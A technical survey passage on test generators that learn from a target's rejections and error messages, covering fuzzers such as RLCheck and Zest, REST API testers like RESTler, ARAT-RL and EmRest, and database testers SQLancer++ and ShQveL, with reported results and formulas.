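Many of these varied inputs still tested much the same code. RLCheck's branch coverage rose quickly and then levelled off, and no tool had the highest coverage on all four programs. Reddy and colleagues suspect that RLCheck relies too heavily on features of the first valid inputs it finds. Averaging may contribute, since a choice that earned 20 once and 0 every time after that still averages 1 after 20 uses. They propose letting the learners forget old results as one remedy. They also tried rewarding new combinations of branches instead of new inputs, but recording coverage slowed RLCheck so much that it did worse on both variety and coverage.

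In *BeDivFuzz*, Nguyen and Grunske (2022) independently compared the same tools and their own on six programs. They measured coverage in one-hour runs and crashes in 24-hour runs, repeating each experiment 30 times. RLCheck again produced very large numbers of varied valid inputs but had the lowest branch coverage. The table shows how many distinct failures each tool found in the two studies, out of all those found by any tool.

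| Tool | Feedback | Reddy and colleagues (5 minutes) | Nguyen and Grunske (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickCheck | None | 6 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| RLCheck | Validity | 4 of 6 | 4 of 9 |
| Zest | Validity and coverage | 5 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| BeDivFuzz | Validity, coverage and structure | Not tested | 8 of 9 |

QuickCheck ignores the target's responses, yet in the second study it found eight crashes, each sooner on average than Zest did. It found one crash in Rhino in 6 minutes, while Zest took 212.

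Speed probably explains most of this. Nguyen and Grunske put the slowdown from recording coverage at a factor of 10 to 100. All nine crashes were in programs that process JavaScript, where random inputs are often valid. On Rhino, more than 30% of random inputs were valid, so even perfect steering could only about triple the number of valid inputs per run, which doesn't make up for the slowdown. On Maven, only 0.09% were valid, so steering could increase the number by a factor of more than 1,000. Ant is also very strict, and feedback clearly helped there. In Reddy and colleagues' five-minute runs, Zest found the Ant bug 90% of the time, RLCheck 50% and QuickCheck 10%.

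Validity feedback is also of little use when the target accepts almost everything, because the generator has few rejections to learn from. Nguyen and Grunske suggest that this is why RLCheck did poorly on Nashorn and Tomcat, two programs they added.

BeDivFuzz rewards variety in another way. It separates the choices that determine an input's structure, such as whether a tree node has a left branch, from those that only fill in values. The full version of BeDivFuzz saves an input only if it is valid, reaches new coverage and has a structure that hasn't already been saved. It also records how often structural changes and value changes have led to new execution traces, and it usually makes the kind of change with the better record.

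To measure the result, Nguyen and Grunske borrowed a formula that ecologists use to describe the diversity of species. If $p_i$ is branch $i$'s share of all branch executions, counted over distinct traces, the effective number of branches is

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four branches with equal shares of the executions give $D = 4$. If one branch accounts for 97% and the others for 1% each, $D$ falls to about 1.2, although ordinary branch coverage is the same in both cases.

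BeDivFuzz had a higher $D$ than all the other tools on four of the six programs, but it found no crash that Zest missed. On Nashorn, it triggered the one known crash in every run, while Zest did so in 66% of runs. On Rhino, it never triggered a crash that Zest found in 16% of its runs. Nguyen and Grunske think BeDivFuzz's controlled changes may miss unusual cases that completely random mutations are more likely to produce.

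## Web services: from status codes to error messages

A web service runs on a remote server, and other programs use it by sending requests over the internet. Testers usually treat the service as a black box, with the response as their only feedback. Most services offer a REST API, a set of web addresses that programs call with standard commands. GET reads data, POST creates something, PUT changes it and DELETE removes it. An operation, such as creating a blog post, is one command at one address. Many services publish a machine-readable description of their operations in the OpenAPI format (formerly Swagger). A test generator can use this description to build requests with the right structure.

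### Status codes as feedback

Each response includes a three-digit status code. The table shows the three groups that matter most for testing, with the meanings given in *Reinforcement Learning-Based REST API Testing with Multi-Coverage* (2024).

| Code | Meaning | Examples | What a test generator does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2xx | Success | 200 (OK), 201 (Created) | Keeps the request and builds on it |
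| 4xx | Client error | 400 (Bad Request), 404 (Not Found) | Changes the request or avoids it |
| 5xx | Server error | 500 (Internal Server Error) | Reports a possible bug |

A 4xx code indicates a problem with the request, which makes it useful for steering tests, while a 5xx code indicates a problem with the service. *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation* (Sahin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a web service crashes while processing a request, the server program around it usually keeps running and returns a 500 code. Testers therefore look for 500 codes instead of crashes, and according to *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022), many studies report the number of 500 codes as the number of bugs found.

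However, a service can return a 500 code without having a bug, for example because its database is offline for maintenance or another company's service failed to respond. Even when a bug does cause the code, the bug may be minor. Sahin and colleagues note that many 500 codes only show that a service didn't check its input properly and should have returned a 4xx code.

Some services make the opposite mistake and report errors under a 200 code, with the explanation in the body of the response. This is common in services that use GraphQL, an alternative to REST, and AI models' refusals often arrive the same way. A generator that checks only the status code would count these rejections as acceptances. Comparing the body with the OpenAPI description can catch some of them, and *Testing RESTful APIs* (2022) lists this check as a general test oracle alongside status codes. For example, the check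 would flag an error message in a response that should contain a blog post.

Web services also store data between requests, so a rejection can depend on every earlier request, whereas a parser's rejection depends only on the input. For example, a request to delete a blog post might return 204 (success, with nothing to send back), and an identical second request might return 404 because the post no longer exists. When Sahin and colleagues reran about 54,600 tests that the tool EvoMaster had generated, 20% failed, partly for this reason.

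### RESTler: building sequences of requests

RESTler, a test generator from Microsoft Research and Columbia University, tests sequences of requests because some requests need values returned by earlier ones. *REST-ler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2018) illustrates this with a small blog service that has five operations. Creating a post returns an ID, such as 5889, which is needed to read, change or delete that post. RESTler infers this dependency from the OpenAPI description, so it never tries to delete a post before creating one.

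RESTler starts with single requests and makes the sequences longer in rounds:

1. It extends each sequence with every request whose required data an earlier response in the sequence can supply.
2. It fills the remaining fields with values from a small dictionary. In the experiments, text fields could contain "sampleString" or nothing, and whole numbers could be 0 or 1.
3. It sends the requests and keeps the sequence if the last response has a 2xx code. Otherwise it discards the sequence and logs the error, and it treats a 500 code as a bug.

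If the service rejects request C after A and B, RESTler never extends the sequence A, B, C. This method resembles bFuzzer's, with whole requests in place of bytes. But a 4xx code doesn't show whether the requests were in the wrong order or one of them contained a wrong value. If an operation requires a date and the dictionary contains none, the service rejects the operation in every sequence, and RESTler never reaches the operations that depend on it.

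Atlidakis and colleagues ran three versions of RESTler on the blog service to measure what dependencies and feedback contribute. They had planted a bug in the service that appears only when a request changes an existing post and includes the correct checksum, a code the service calculates from the post's text. Each version tried every sequence of up to three requests that its rules allowed.

| Version | Share of 4xx responses | Lines of code covered | Found the planted bug |
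|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies, no feedback | 60% | About 150 | Yes |
| Feedback, no dependencies | 26% | Up to 130 | No |
| Both | 20% | About 150 | Yes |

The first and last rows isolate the effect of feedback, which reduced the share of 4xx responses from 60% to 20%. Coverage stayed the same, but with feedback RESTler needed fewer than 800 tests instead of more than 4,600, and 179 seconds instead of 1,750. The version without dependencies had few rejections but the lowest coverage. Only two of the five operations, listing all posts and creating one, work without an ID, so repeating those two could keep the rejection rate low. The blog service has only 189 lines of code, and the percentages could be very different on a large service.

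Atlidakis and colleagues also tested GitLab, a widely used platform for storing and sharing code. They used four of its operations for commits, which are saved changes to a project. Each operation had an average of 17 combinations of values, which gives 68 possible requests and $68^4$, or about 21 million, possible sequences of four requests. RESTler kept 2,153 valid sequences of that length. As the sequences grew from one request to three, coverage beyond GitLab's startup code increased from 498 to 1,453 lines. Adding a fourth request covered only 33 more lines.

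RESTler tested five groups of GitLab operations for five hours each and found four distinct bugs, two in the operations for commits and two in the operations for code repositories. One appears when a user creates a project and then submits a commit with an empty branch name. GitLab should have rejected the empty name with a 4xx code, but it returned a 500.

RESTler counts two failures as the same bug if the request sequence that triggered one ends with the entire sequence that triggered the other. Raw failure counts can be misleading without this grouping. A version of RESTler that extended sequences at random triggered at least three times as many 500 codes in the two affected groups as the systematic version, but both versions found the same four bugs.

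Researchers at Microsoft later worked on the data inside requests, the part that RESTler's small dictionary handles worst. They tried several ways of changing the structure of a request's body, took example values from the API description and learned new values from the service's earlier responses. If one response contains a valid region name, for example, a later request can reuse it. They ran the best combination on several services in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. It triggered hundreds of 500 codes, which they traced to 17 distinct bugs. Azure's developers confirmed all 17 and had fixed or were fixing them.

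### ARAT-RL: a reward for rejections

RLCheck earns a reward for each new valid input and a penalty for each invalid one. *Adaptive REST API Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Sinha and Orso, 2023) presents ARAT-RL, a tool for testing web services that does almost the reverse, assigning a reward of −1 for a 2xx status code and +1 for a 4xx or 500 code.

Kim and colleagues chose these rewards because ARAT-RL uses them to decide which operation to test next. An operation that has just succeeded needs less testing, while one that keeps failing may need different values or contain a bug. In their example, a service stores products, their configurations and the features of each configuration. ARAT-RL creates a product first because the product name is the parameter that appears most often in the API description. Once that succeeds, the operation loses priority, so ARAT-RL moves on to configurations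 and features instead of creating more products.

Each parameter starts with a priority $Q$ equal to the number of times it appears in the description. After each response, ARAT-RL updates the priorities of the parameters it used:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.1\,(r + 0.99\,Q_{\max} - Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $Q_{\max}$ is the highest priority among the operation's parameters. If a parameter has a priority of 5 and no other parameter in the operation has a higher one, a success lowers its priority to 4.895 and a rejection or server error raises it to 5.095. ARAT-RL then chooses the operation whose parameters have the highest average priority.

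A drawback of this scheme is that an operation gains priority at the same rate whether it keeps crashing the service or ARAT-RL can't produce a valid request for it. This may have been a problem with Market Service, one of the services Kim and colleagues tested. Market Service requires email addresses and phone numbers in specific formats, and ARAT-RL never created a user, so it couldn't properly test the operations that need one.

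The rewards also affect fewer decisions than the description of the method suggests. ARAT-RL chooses an operation's parameters and the source of their values at random with a probability that starts at 10%. In the published algorithm, this probability is multiplied by 1.1 after every request, so it reaches 100% after 25 of the tens of thousands of requests that ARAT-RL typically sent in an hour. From then on, the rewards influence only the choice of operation.

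Kim and colleagues compared ARAT-RL with RESTler, EvoMaster and Morest on ten services, with ten one-hour runs each. ARAT-RL covered 36.25% of the branches on average, compared with 29.31% for Morest, 26.45% for EvoMaster and 16.54% for RESTler. When they removed parts of ARAT-RL one at a time, they found that prioritisation by reward contributed the most, followed by reusing names and values from earlier requests and responses.

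Two services account for almost all of the seemingly much larger lead in fault counts. The table adds up the faults from all ten runs.

| Services | ARAT-RL | Morest | EvoMaster | RESTler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person Controller | 943 | 274 | 221 | 58 |
| LanguageTool | 122 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| The other eight | 60 | 53 | 50 | 52 |
| Total | 1,125 | 327 | 319 | 110 |

Kim and colleagues counted two 500 responses as different faults if their stack traces differed. A stack trace lists the functions that were running when the error occurred. If a response had none, they compared its text after removing timestamps and similar details. Sahin and colleagues avoid counting this way because error responses can vary at random. They write that in a 2026 competition between test generators, a tool could find any number of "unique" faults on some services by repeating one request. They instead count the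 operations that returned at least one 500 code, which is cruder but much harder to inflate.

### What an error message adds

ARAT-RL and the 2018 version of RESTler use the status code to guide testing, but not the explanation that often comes with it. Suppose a hotel's booking service accepts requests with six fields: start date, end date, number of guests, room type, currency and email address. A test generator requests a room from 10 June to 3 June, and the service returns a 400 code.

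If the cause is a single field or a conflict between two fields, the generator has 21 possible causes to consider (6 single fields and 15 pairs). If the response also contains the message "end date must be after start date", only one of them remains, and the message describes the rule. The generator can pick a start date, add a few nights to get the end date and leave the other four fields unchanged.

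Finding the same rule from status codes would take many more requests. Suppose the service's other checks reject 90% of requests whatever the dates are. If the generator sends 20 requests with the dates in the wrong order, there is a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) that all of them fail even if the order doesn't matter. The generator needs 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%, and it can find the rule only if it is already comparing the two dates.

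The rule also suggests where to look for bugs. The word "after" implies that the service should reject a stay that starts and ends on the same day and accept one that ends the next day, so both are good tests. Reversed dates should always produce a 4xx code. *RESTifAI* (2025) describes a test generator that uses a language model and found that a hotel-software company's service accepted an "until" date before the "from" date. The service never rejected such dates, so no error message could have revealed the rule.

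Error messages are especially valuable for rules that link several parameters, because a tester may have no other source for them. *Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021) reports that the OpenAPI format had no way to express such rules. Its example is YouTube's search, which can limit results to videos published after one date and before another. The study states the rule backwards, requiring the "after" date to be the later one, which would leave almost no videos to find. In the hotel software's Inventory Service, 30 of the 138 tests that RESTifAI generated were invalid, a high number that the RESTifAI paper attributes to business rules missing from the API description.

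### EmRest: statistics over error messages

*Effective REST APIs Testing with Error Message Analysis* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces EmRest, a test generator that uses these messages. For each parameter of an operation, EmRest first identifies the possible strategies for assigning a value. For a booking's end date, these might include leaving it out, choosing a random date or copying one from an earlier response.

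Trying every combination of strategies would take too many requests, so EmRest uses combinatorial testing, which selects a small set of combinations that covers the important interactions. For example, four parameters with three strategies each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen requests can cover every pair of strategies for any two parameters.

EmRest sends these requests and analyses the messages that come with 4xx codes to infer which combinations of strategies are invalid. It excludes those combinations, selects new requests from the rest and repeats the process. In the booking example, suppose all nine requests return a 400 code, four with the message "invalid email address" and five with "end date must be after start date". The codes are identical, but a generator that also uses the messages can separate the two groups and look for what the requests in each have in common.

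The constraints EmRest infers are therefore forbidden combinations of strategies. This suits a rule such as "specify either a city or a postcode, but not both", because the generator can exclude the combination that fills in both fields. It suits a rule about the order of two dates less well. Two random dates are in the right order about half the time, so excluding the combination that picks both at random loses valid requests, while keeping it leads to more rejections. To enforce the order directly, a generator has to turn the error message into a rule about the values themselves.

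EmRest uses the messages that accompany 4xx codes to get its requests accepted. After it has found valid strategies, it mutates them to test how the service handles abnormal input. It also sorts the messages that accompany 5xx codes into categories, uses them to identify the operations most likely to contain bugs, and sends more requests to those operations.

Xu and colleagues tested EmRest on 16 real-world APIs. It covered more operations than the existing tools on only half of them, but it found 226 unique bugs that the other tools missed. EmRest also mutates requests and does extra testing on suspicious operations, so the bug count doesn't show how many of those bugs it found by learning constraints from 4xx messages.

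Sahin and colleagues, who include developers of EvoMaster, later ran EmRest, ARAT-RL, RESTler and three other tools on 36 services. They measured the share of operations for which each tool got at least one 2xx response. EvoMaster averaged 47.4%, RESTler 23.6%, ARAT-RL 13.8% and EmRest 5.6%. These results seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues.

But EmRest got 2xx responses from only three of the 36 services, and on two of those it had the highest share of all six tools. According to Sahin and colleagues, EmRest and the other recent research tools crashed or failed to send any requests in most runs. Common causes included small mistakes in a service's OpenAPI description and an address prefix that the tool didn't add. A tool that never gets a response can't learn from error messages. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these prototypes break easily on new services, but it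 provides almost no evidence about the value of the messages.

### Vague messages and messages the generator can't act on

Some services keep their error messages vague on purpose. A login page that responds "wrong username or password" doesn't reveal which was wrong, because that would help an attacker. Details can also get lost in the many large services that consist of smaller ones behind a gateway, a server that forwards each request and returns the response. *RESTberus* (2026) found that gateways can return the same error message for different failures. In its sample of failures, using the response text alone to decide whether two had the same cause gave the right answer in 82.0% of cases. Adding traces, which record the path of each request through the smaller services, raised this to 91.0%. A black-box tester has no access to traces and would report some distinct bugs as one.

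A clear and correct message can still be useless to the test generator. If a service requires a login, the generator can't guess a valid password from the message "please log in". Many services issue a temporary token at login and require it with every later request. Of the 24 research tools that Sahin and colleagues surveyed, only eight could obtain such tokens. When they gave EvoMaster credentials for the 15 services in their set that needed them, its code coverage rose by 9.3% on average. On one payment service it rose by only 0.1%, because EvoMaster's requests still had to pass the service's data checks.

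### Language models as readers of error messages

Error messages are written for people, and a language model can interpret wording that no programmer anticipated. *LlamaRestTest* (2025) presents a test generator that uses two small language models fine-tuned for this purpose. One proposes parameter values, and the other reads the parameters' descriptions and the service's response to infer dependencies between them. In one example, a map service requires an area, which the user can specify in one of several ways. If a request omits the area, the service responds that the query lacks a parameter. The second model infers that exactly one of the alternatives must be present, and the next request includes only one.

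The model takes time to process each response, so the generator sends fewer requests per hour. As with recording coverage, the slowdown is worthwhile mainly on a target that rejects nearly everything. The generator can reduce the slowdown by using the model only when a new kind of message appears and applying the resulting rule to all later requests.

Language models can also take a message too literally. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling outside tools. Many of these tools are simple wrappers around REST APIs, and their error messages often recommend something only a human developer can do, such as editing a configuration file or signing in on a web page. Most agents stopped when they received such advice, even though they could have solved the problem with their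 own tools. More capable models stopped more often. The agents were trying to complete tasks, not find bugs, but a test generator that relies on a language model would receive the same kind of advice.

*Self-Reflective APIs* (Chethan, 2026) proposes that services add a machine-readable suggestion to each error, naming the exact parameters to change. Chethan expects this to help mainly when a model can't guess the fix, for example because it depends on a company's internal rules. This expectation comes from an informal trial with everyday tasks, in which a model did about equally well with and without the suggestions. Chethan doesn't treat the trial as a result, because the ordinary error messages may already have contained the answers.

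The generator should test a rule from any source before relying on it, since the message may be wrong or the model may have misread it. This takes little work if the generator starts from a request the service has accepted. If the service accepts a booking from 3 to 10 June and rejects the same booking with the dates swapped, the rule about the dates is probably right. If it accepts both, either the rule is wrong or the service has failed to enforce it, and a person may have to decide which. The tester should reset the service between the two requests, because the first booking may have taken the last room.

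## Databases: learning which SQL features a system accepts

Most databases take their commands in SQL, a language for creating tables, filling them with data and querying them. A test generator can send a database thousands of SQL queries per second. At that speed it can count how often each part of the language leads to a rejection, so it doesn't need to interpret individual error messages as EmRest does for web services.

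### One language, many dialects

SQL has a standard, but each database implements its own dialect. Unlike MySQL, PostgreSQL can index a subset of a table's rows. CrateDB has no command for creating an index. SQLite didn't support RIGHT JOIN, a standard way to combine two tables, until 2022.

Testers usually deal with this by writing a separate generator for each database. SQLancer, a widely used testing tool, has generators for 22 databases, averaging 3,729 lines of code each. In *Scaling Automated Database System Testing*, Zhong and Rigger (2026) tried to reuse its PostgreSQL generator for CrateDB, whose developers describe it as compatible with PostgreSQL. They had to add 309 lines and delete 987, mostly to avoid syntax errors. Their experiment showed that if they had ignored those errors, fewer than 1% of the queries would have been valid.

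Limiting tests to common SQL features doesn't solve the problem either. Zhong and Rigger later took tests that had exposed bugs in one database and ran them on 18 databases. The tests used mostly common features, but on average only 48% ran without an error, and no test ran on all 18.

A rejected query is especially wasteful when testing for logic bugs, in which a database returns a wrong result without an error message. One test oracle for such bugs, Ternary Logic Partitioning, relies on an SQL condition being true, false or unknown for each row. It runs a query without a condition, then runs it three more times, selecting in turn the rows for which a random condition is true, false and unknown. The last three results together should contain the same rows as the first.

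SQLite failed this check on a table with a single row. It returned the row for both the condition `c0 = REPLACE(1, '', 0)` and its negation, so the parts added up to two rows. The bug had gone unnoticed for about ten years. If SQLite had rejected any of these queries, the oracle could not have compared the results.

### How SQLancer++ learns a dialect

Zhong and Rigger built SQLancer++, a generator that starts with the same set of SQL features for every database and learns which of them the database accepts. A feature can be a statement type, keyword, operator, function or data type, and SQLancer++ has 124 of them. It also labels combinations of a function and an argument type, such as SIN1INT for the sine function applied to an integer. These labels let SQLancer++ learn that a strict database accepts `SIN(1)` but rejects `SIN('a')`.

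SQLancer++ learns about queries in four steps:

1. It builds a random query, choosing with equal probability among the features available at each point, and records the label of every feature it uses.
2. It runs the query on the database.
3. If the query succeeds, it counts a success for every feature in the query. If the database returns an error, it counts a failure for every feature.
4. After every 100,000 test cases, it estimates each feature's probability of success and stops generating the features that almost always fail. The remaining features share the choices equally.

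Statements that create tables or insert data follow a simpler rule. SQLancer++ drops a feature once it has failed a set number of times.

SQLancer++ also uses the commands a database accepts to track what the database contains. When the database accepts a command to create a table, SQLancer++ records the table and its columns so that later queries can refer to them. Other tools query the database for this information, but each database stores it differently, so the tester has to write more code for each one.

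### Estimating a feature's probability of success

Suppose a feature has appeared in $N$ queries, of which $y$ succeeded. If each query containing the feature succeeds independently with an unknown probability $\theta$, the chance of seeing exactly $y$ successes is

$$p(y \mid \theta) = \binom{N}{y}\,\theta^y (1-\theta)^{N-y}$$

Before the first query, SQLancer++ treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so $p(\theta) = 1$. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each value of $\theta$ after the queries is proportional to $p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$. The binomial coefficient doesn't depend on $\theta$ and drops out, which leaves

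$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto \theta^y (1-\theta)^{N-y}$$

A $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ distribution is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. Matching the exponents gives $a = y+1$ and $b = N-y+1$, so

$$\theta \mid y \sim \text{Beta}(y+1,\; N-y+1)$$

Typos uses the same distribution to rate its patterns.

In Zhong and Rigger's example, a feature has failed in all of 400 queries, and the user has set the minimum acceptable probability of success at 1%. The distribution is then $\text{Beta}(1, 401)$, and the share of it below 1% is

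$$P(\theta < 0.01) = 1 - 0.99^{401} \approx 0.98$$

This is above the 95% cutoff, so SQLancer++ marks the feature as unsupported. About 300 failures in a row would have been enough, or about 3,000 if the minimum were 0.1% instead of 1%. A single success among the 400 queries would have lowered the share to 91%, and the feature would have stayed in use.

SQLancer++ uses its estimates more crudely than Typos does. It only separates features that almost never work from the rest, so it generates a feature that works 2% of the time as often as one that always works. Unlike Typos, it never retries a suppressed feature in the same run. It can also save what it has learned and load it in later runs, which would carry over any mistakes.

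The formula assumes that a feature's probability of success stays constant. This is only approximately true in SQLancer++, because when the tool suppresses one feature, the features that used to appear alongside it start to succeed more often. The same assumption matters when a tester counts an AI model's refusals of a repeated request.

### Which feature caused the rejection

When a query that uses five features succeeds, the database must support all five, at least in that combination. When the query fails, a single feature may be the cause, but SQLancer++ counts a failure for all five. This is an example of what machine-learning researchers call the credit assignment problem, tracing a result back to its cause.

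The minimum success rate is only 1%, so most supported features are not wrongly blamed in this way. Suppose a supported feature always appears with four others, each of which causes a rejection 20% of the time. The supported feature then succeeds in $0.8^4$, or 41%, of its queries. Its success rate would fall below 1% only if every query included at least 21 such other features.

A supported feature is likely to be mistaken for an unsupported one only if it almost always appears with something the database rejects. Zhong and Rigger showed how this can happen in a later experiment, where they had a tool learn new functions and operators without the data types these require, and most of them failed. For example, a function that adds up the elements of an array looks unsupported if the generator never creates an array.

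SQLancer++ reduces the problem by starting with simple queries, whose expressions have one level of nesting, and adding a level after every 100,000 test cases, up to a maximum of three. Early queries contain few features, so each failure has few possible causes, and SQLancer++ can remove many unsupported features before it builds complex queries.

Some rejections aren't caused by a single feature. PostgreSQL accepts `ASIN(1)` but rejects `ASIN(2)` because the arcsine of 2 is undefined. Some features work separately but not together, and others require another feature. Zhong and Rigger note that SQLancer++ doesn't model such relationships.

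### Higher validity, few additional bugs

Zhong and Rigger compared SQLancer++ with a version that ignores the database's responses, in ten 24-hour runs on each of three databases. The table shows validity rates and line coverage.

| Database | Validity rate, no feedback | Validity rate, feedback | Line coverage, no feedback | Line coverage, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 24.9% | 97.7% | 30.0% | 30.5% |
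| PostgreSQL | 21.6% | 52.4% | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| DuckDB | 24.6% | 64.2% | 31.4% | 31.6% |

The validity rate almost quadrupled on SQLite, which converts most values to whatever type an operation needs. It rose less on PostgreSQL, which often reports type mismatches. The rate settled in less than a minute on both. But line coverage increased by at most half a percentage point on any of the three databases.

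Zhong and Rigger counted bugs on a different database, an older version of CrateDB. They ran SQLancer++ for one hour at a time, five times with feedback and five times without, and treated two failing tests as the same bug if the same code change had fixed both. SQLancer++ found an average of 11.4 distinct bugs with feedback and 9.8 without. They didn't publish a validity rate for CrateDB or the variation between runs, so the size of this 16% gain is uncertain.

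The number of bugs probably rose so much less than the validity rates partly because most bugs that are easy to trigger turn up even without feedback. About a quarter of the queries on the three databases were valid without it, and a fast generator produces a great many queries. Feedback therefore helps mainly with rare bugs. If a bug appears $\lambda$ times an hour on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in an hour is about $1 - e^{-\lambda}$. Four times as many valid queries raise this chance from 99.3% to almost 100% for a bug that appears five times an hour, and from 10% to 33% for one that appears once in ten hours.

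In the CrateDB runs, SQLancer++ produced an average of 67,878 failing tests per hour with feedback, or about 6,000 for every distinct bug, compared with 55,412 per hour without feedback. Most of the additional failures were repeats. SQLancer++ filters out most repeats using its feature labels. If a new failing test contains all the features of an earlier one, it sets the new test aside as a possible duplicate. This left 35.8 tests per hour for a person to examine.

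Feedback raises the number of valid queries per hour by a smaller factor than it raises the validity rate, because a database can often reject a query without running it but has to run a valid one. Rejected queries also add to line coverage, because the database executes code to parse and check them.

Feedback can only remove features from SQLancer++'s fixed list of 124, so the tool cannot reach code that requires other features, with or without feedback. SQLancer's handwritten PostgreSQL generator had a validity rate of 25.1%, less than half that of SQLancer++, but it covered 32.3% of the code, compared with 26.3% for SQLancer++. A higher validity rate therefore does not guarantee higher coverage. Zhong and Rigger think the handwritten generator's low validity rate may be due to additional PostgreSQL-specific features, which are complex and fail often.

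### What the total of 196 bugs measures

In a separate campaign that ran for about four months and then on and off for several more, Zhong and Rigger found 196 previously unknown bugs in 18 databases with SQLancer++, including 140 logic bugs and 34 crashes. The developers fixed 180 of the bugs.

This total shows that one generator can find bugs in many databases with little adaptation, an average of 16 lines of code per database. SQLancer had no generator for the databases that contained 138 of the bugs, and the other 58 involved features that its generators lacked. The total doesn't show how much the feedback contributed, because Zhong and Rigger didn't run a similar campaign without feedback.

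SQLancer++ treats nearly every rejection as a property of the dialect, so like other generators steered by rejections, it can miss bugs that make a database reject valid input. SQLancer instead lets the user list certain errors as expected. According to *DIRT* (2026), SQLancer doesn't report those errors and continues testing. An error that isn't on the list can then reveal a bug. Writing the list takes time, and SQLancer++ avoids most of that work.

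### ShQveL: new features from a language model

A language model can suggest features that aren't on SQLancer++'s list, but having it write every query is slow. In *Automated Database Testing via LLM-Synthesized SQL Features*, Zhong and Rigger (2026) tested DuckDB for six hours with SQLancer++ and with Fuzz4All, which uses a language model to write every query. Fuzz4All covered more branches (24.5% compared with 21.3%), although fewer of its statements were valid. But it produced only 183,000 statements and found no bugs, while SQLancer++ produced almost 42 million and found two.

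Zhong and Rigger's own tool, ShQveL, calls a language model only while it is learning new features. It takes a statement from an extended version of SQLancer++'s generator and leaves part of it blank:

`SELECT COL ?? 1 FROM TAB`

ShQveL gives the model this sketch, the commands that created the table, and a summary of the database's documentation. The model suggests ways to fill the blank, and ShQveL runs each completed statement on the database. If the database accepts the statement, ShQveL adds the suggestion to the generator. Otherwise, ShQveL discards the suggestion. In this example, the database accepts `<>` ("not equal to") and rejects `AND`. The generator can then use `<>` in millions of queries without calling the model again. ShQveL learned about 400 such fragments per database in six hours, for less than one US dollar.

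The sketch also makes it easier to tell what caused a rejection. Most of the statement is ordinary SQL that the database usually accepts, so the new fragment is the likely cause. If a sketch has several blanks, any of the new fragments could be the cause. ShQveL also learns data types before the functions that use them, so it can test an array function on a real array.

A database can accept a fragment once by coincidence, because some fragments contain placeholders that the generator replaces with random values each time. If an operator works only on numbers but the random text happens to be "0", the database may convert the text to a number and accept the statement. ShQveL would then wrongly record that the operator works on text. It therefore keeps counting successes and failures during testing, using SQLancer++'s Beta model, and drops fragments that often fail. When Zhong and Rigger turned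 off this check, the validity rate fell by 65.1% on SQLite, 34.1% on DuckDB and 31.8% on PostgreSQL.

The random values can also expose bugs that a model's own examples would probably miss. For example, ShQveL learned a CrateDB setting for the number of copies of a table. CrateDB correctly rejected a value of 1,000 with an error message, but 1,925,152,226 made it hang and crash.

The new features increased coverage far more than validity feedback had. In 24-hour runs, line coverage rose from 30.3% with SQLancer++ to 41.3% with ShQveL on SQLite, from 25.4% to 31.6% on PostgreSQL, and from 31.6% to 44.6% on DuckDB. In a long campaign on five databases, ShQveL found 55 previously unknown bugs, none of which SQLancer++ could have detected. Despite the higher coverage, ShQveL found no new logic bugs in SQLite or PostgreSQL, which other tools had already tested for years.

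A fragment that the database accepts may still be unsuitable for the test oracle. If a condition contains a function that returns a different random number each time, the combined results of the query's three parts won't match the result of the whole query, even though the database is working correctly. ShQveL averaged 17 false alarms of this general kind in one-hour runs on PostgreSQL. Zhong and Rigger examined them by hand and listed 20 names for ShQveL to exclude. A 24-hour run with that list produced no false alarms of this kind.

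ShQveL can also learn only what fits into the blanks that its developers have defined. For example, it can't add a comparison between a pair of columns and the result of another query, so it can't trigger a SQLite bug that involves one. In *Agentic Evolution of SQL Test Generators*, Zhong and Rigger (2026) use an AI coding agent to add such structures to the generator's source code. The database may accept a target query that the modified generator can't produce, and even if the generator can produce it, random runs may not do so in a reasonable time. The agent therefore has to supply the exact series of choices that leads the generator to the query. A separate program replays these choices through the generator and compares the result with the target. Using the extended generators, Zhong and Rigger found 44 developer-confirmed bugs in SQLite, DuckDB and PostgreSQL.

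### KernelGPT: errors from the testing tool

A language model can also use error messages to correct its own output. *FuzzySQL* (2026) describes a tool that repairs SQL after a database rejects it. The tool first checks the error for a known code or keyword and, if it finds one, applies a fixed repair, such as adding a missing statement. For other repairable errors, it gives the SQL and the database's message to a language model, runs the corrected version and repeats this if a new error appears.

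KernelGPT works in a similar way, but the errors it uses come from the testing tool rather than the target, which is the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use the kernel's services through system calls, and Syzkaller, a leading kernel fuzzer, tests the kernel with sequences of these calls. Many calls pass a command number and a block of data to a device driver, and each driver interprets them differently. Syzkaller therefore needs a written specification of the commands and data that each driver expects. Experts write most of these specifications by hand, and many are missing.

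*KernelGPT* (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write the missing specifications from the kernel's source code. Two Syzkaller programs, syz-extract and syz-generate, then check each specification for errors such as an undefined data type or a wrong constant name. KernelGPT matches each error message to the part of the specification that caused it and gives both to GPT-4 with the relevant source code. GPT-4 writes a corrected version.

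In ShQveL, the database under test accepts or rejects the SQL, so an acceptance is direct evidence about the target. An error from syz-extract or syz-generate means that Syzkaller can't use the specification. It doesn't show what the kernel accepts, because the kernel hasn't received any test input at that stage.

KernelGPT produced valid specifications at the first attempt for 85 of the 141 drivers and network sockets with missing specifications, and after repair for 42 of the remaining 56. A specification counted as valid if Syzkaller's tools accepted it. These tools mainly check form, so a specification can pass with a well-formed command number that the driver doesn't recognise.

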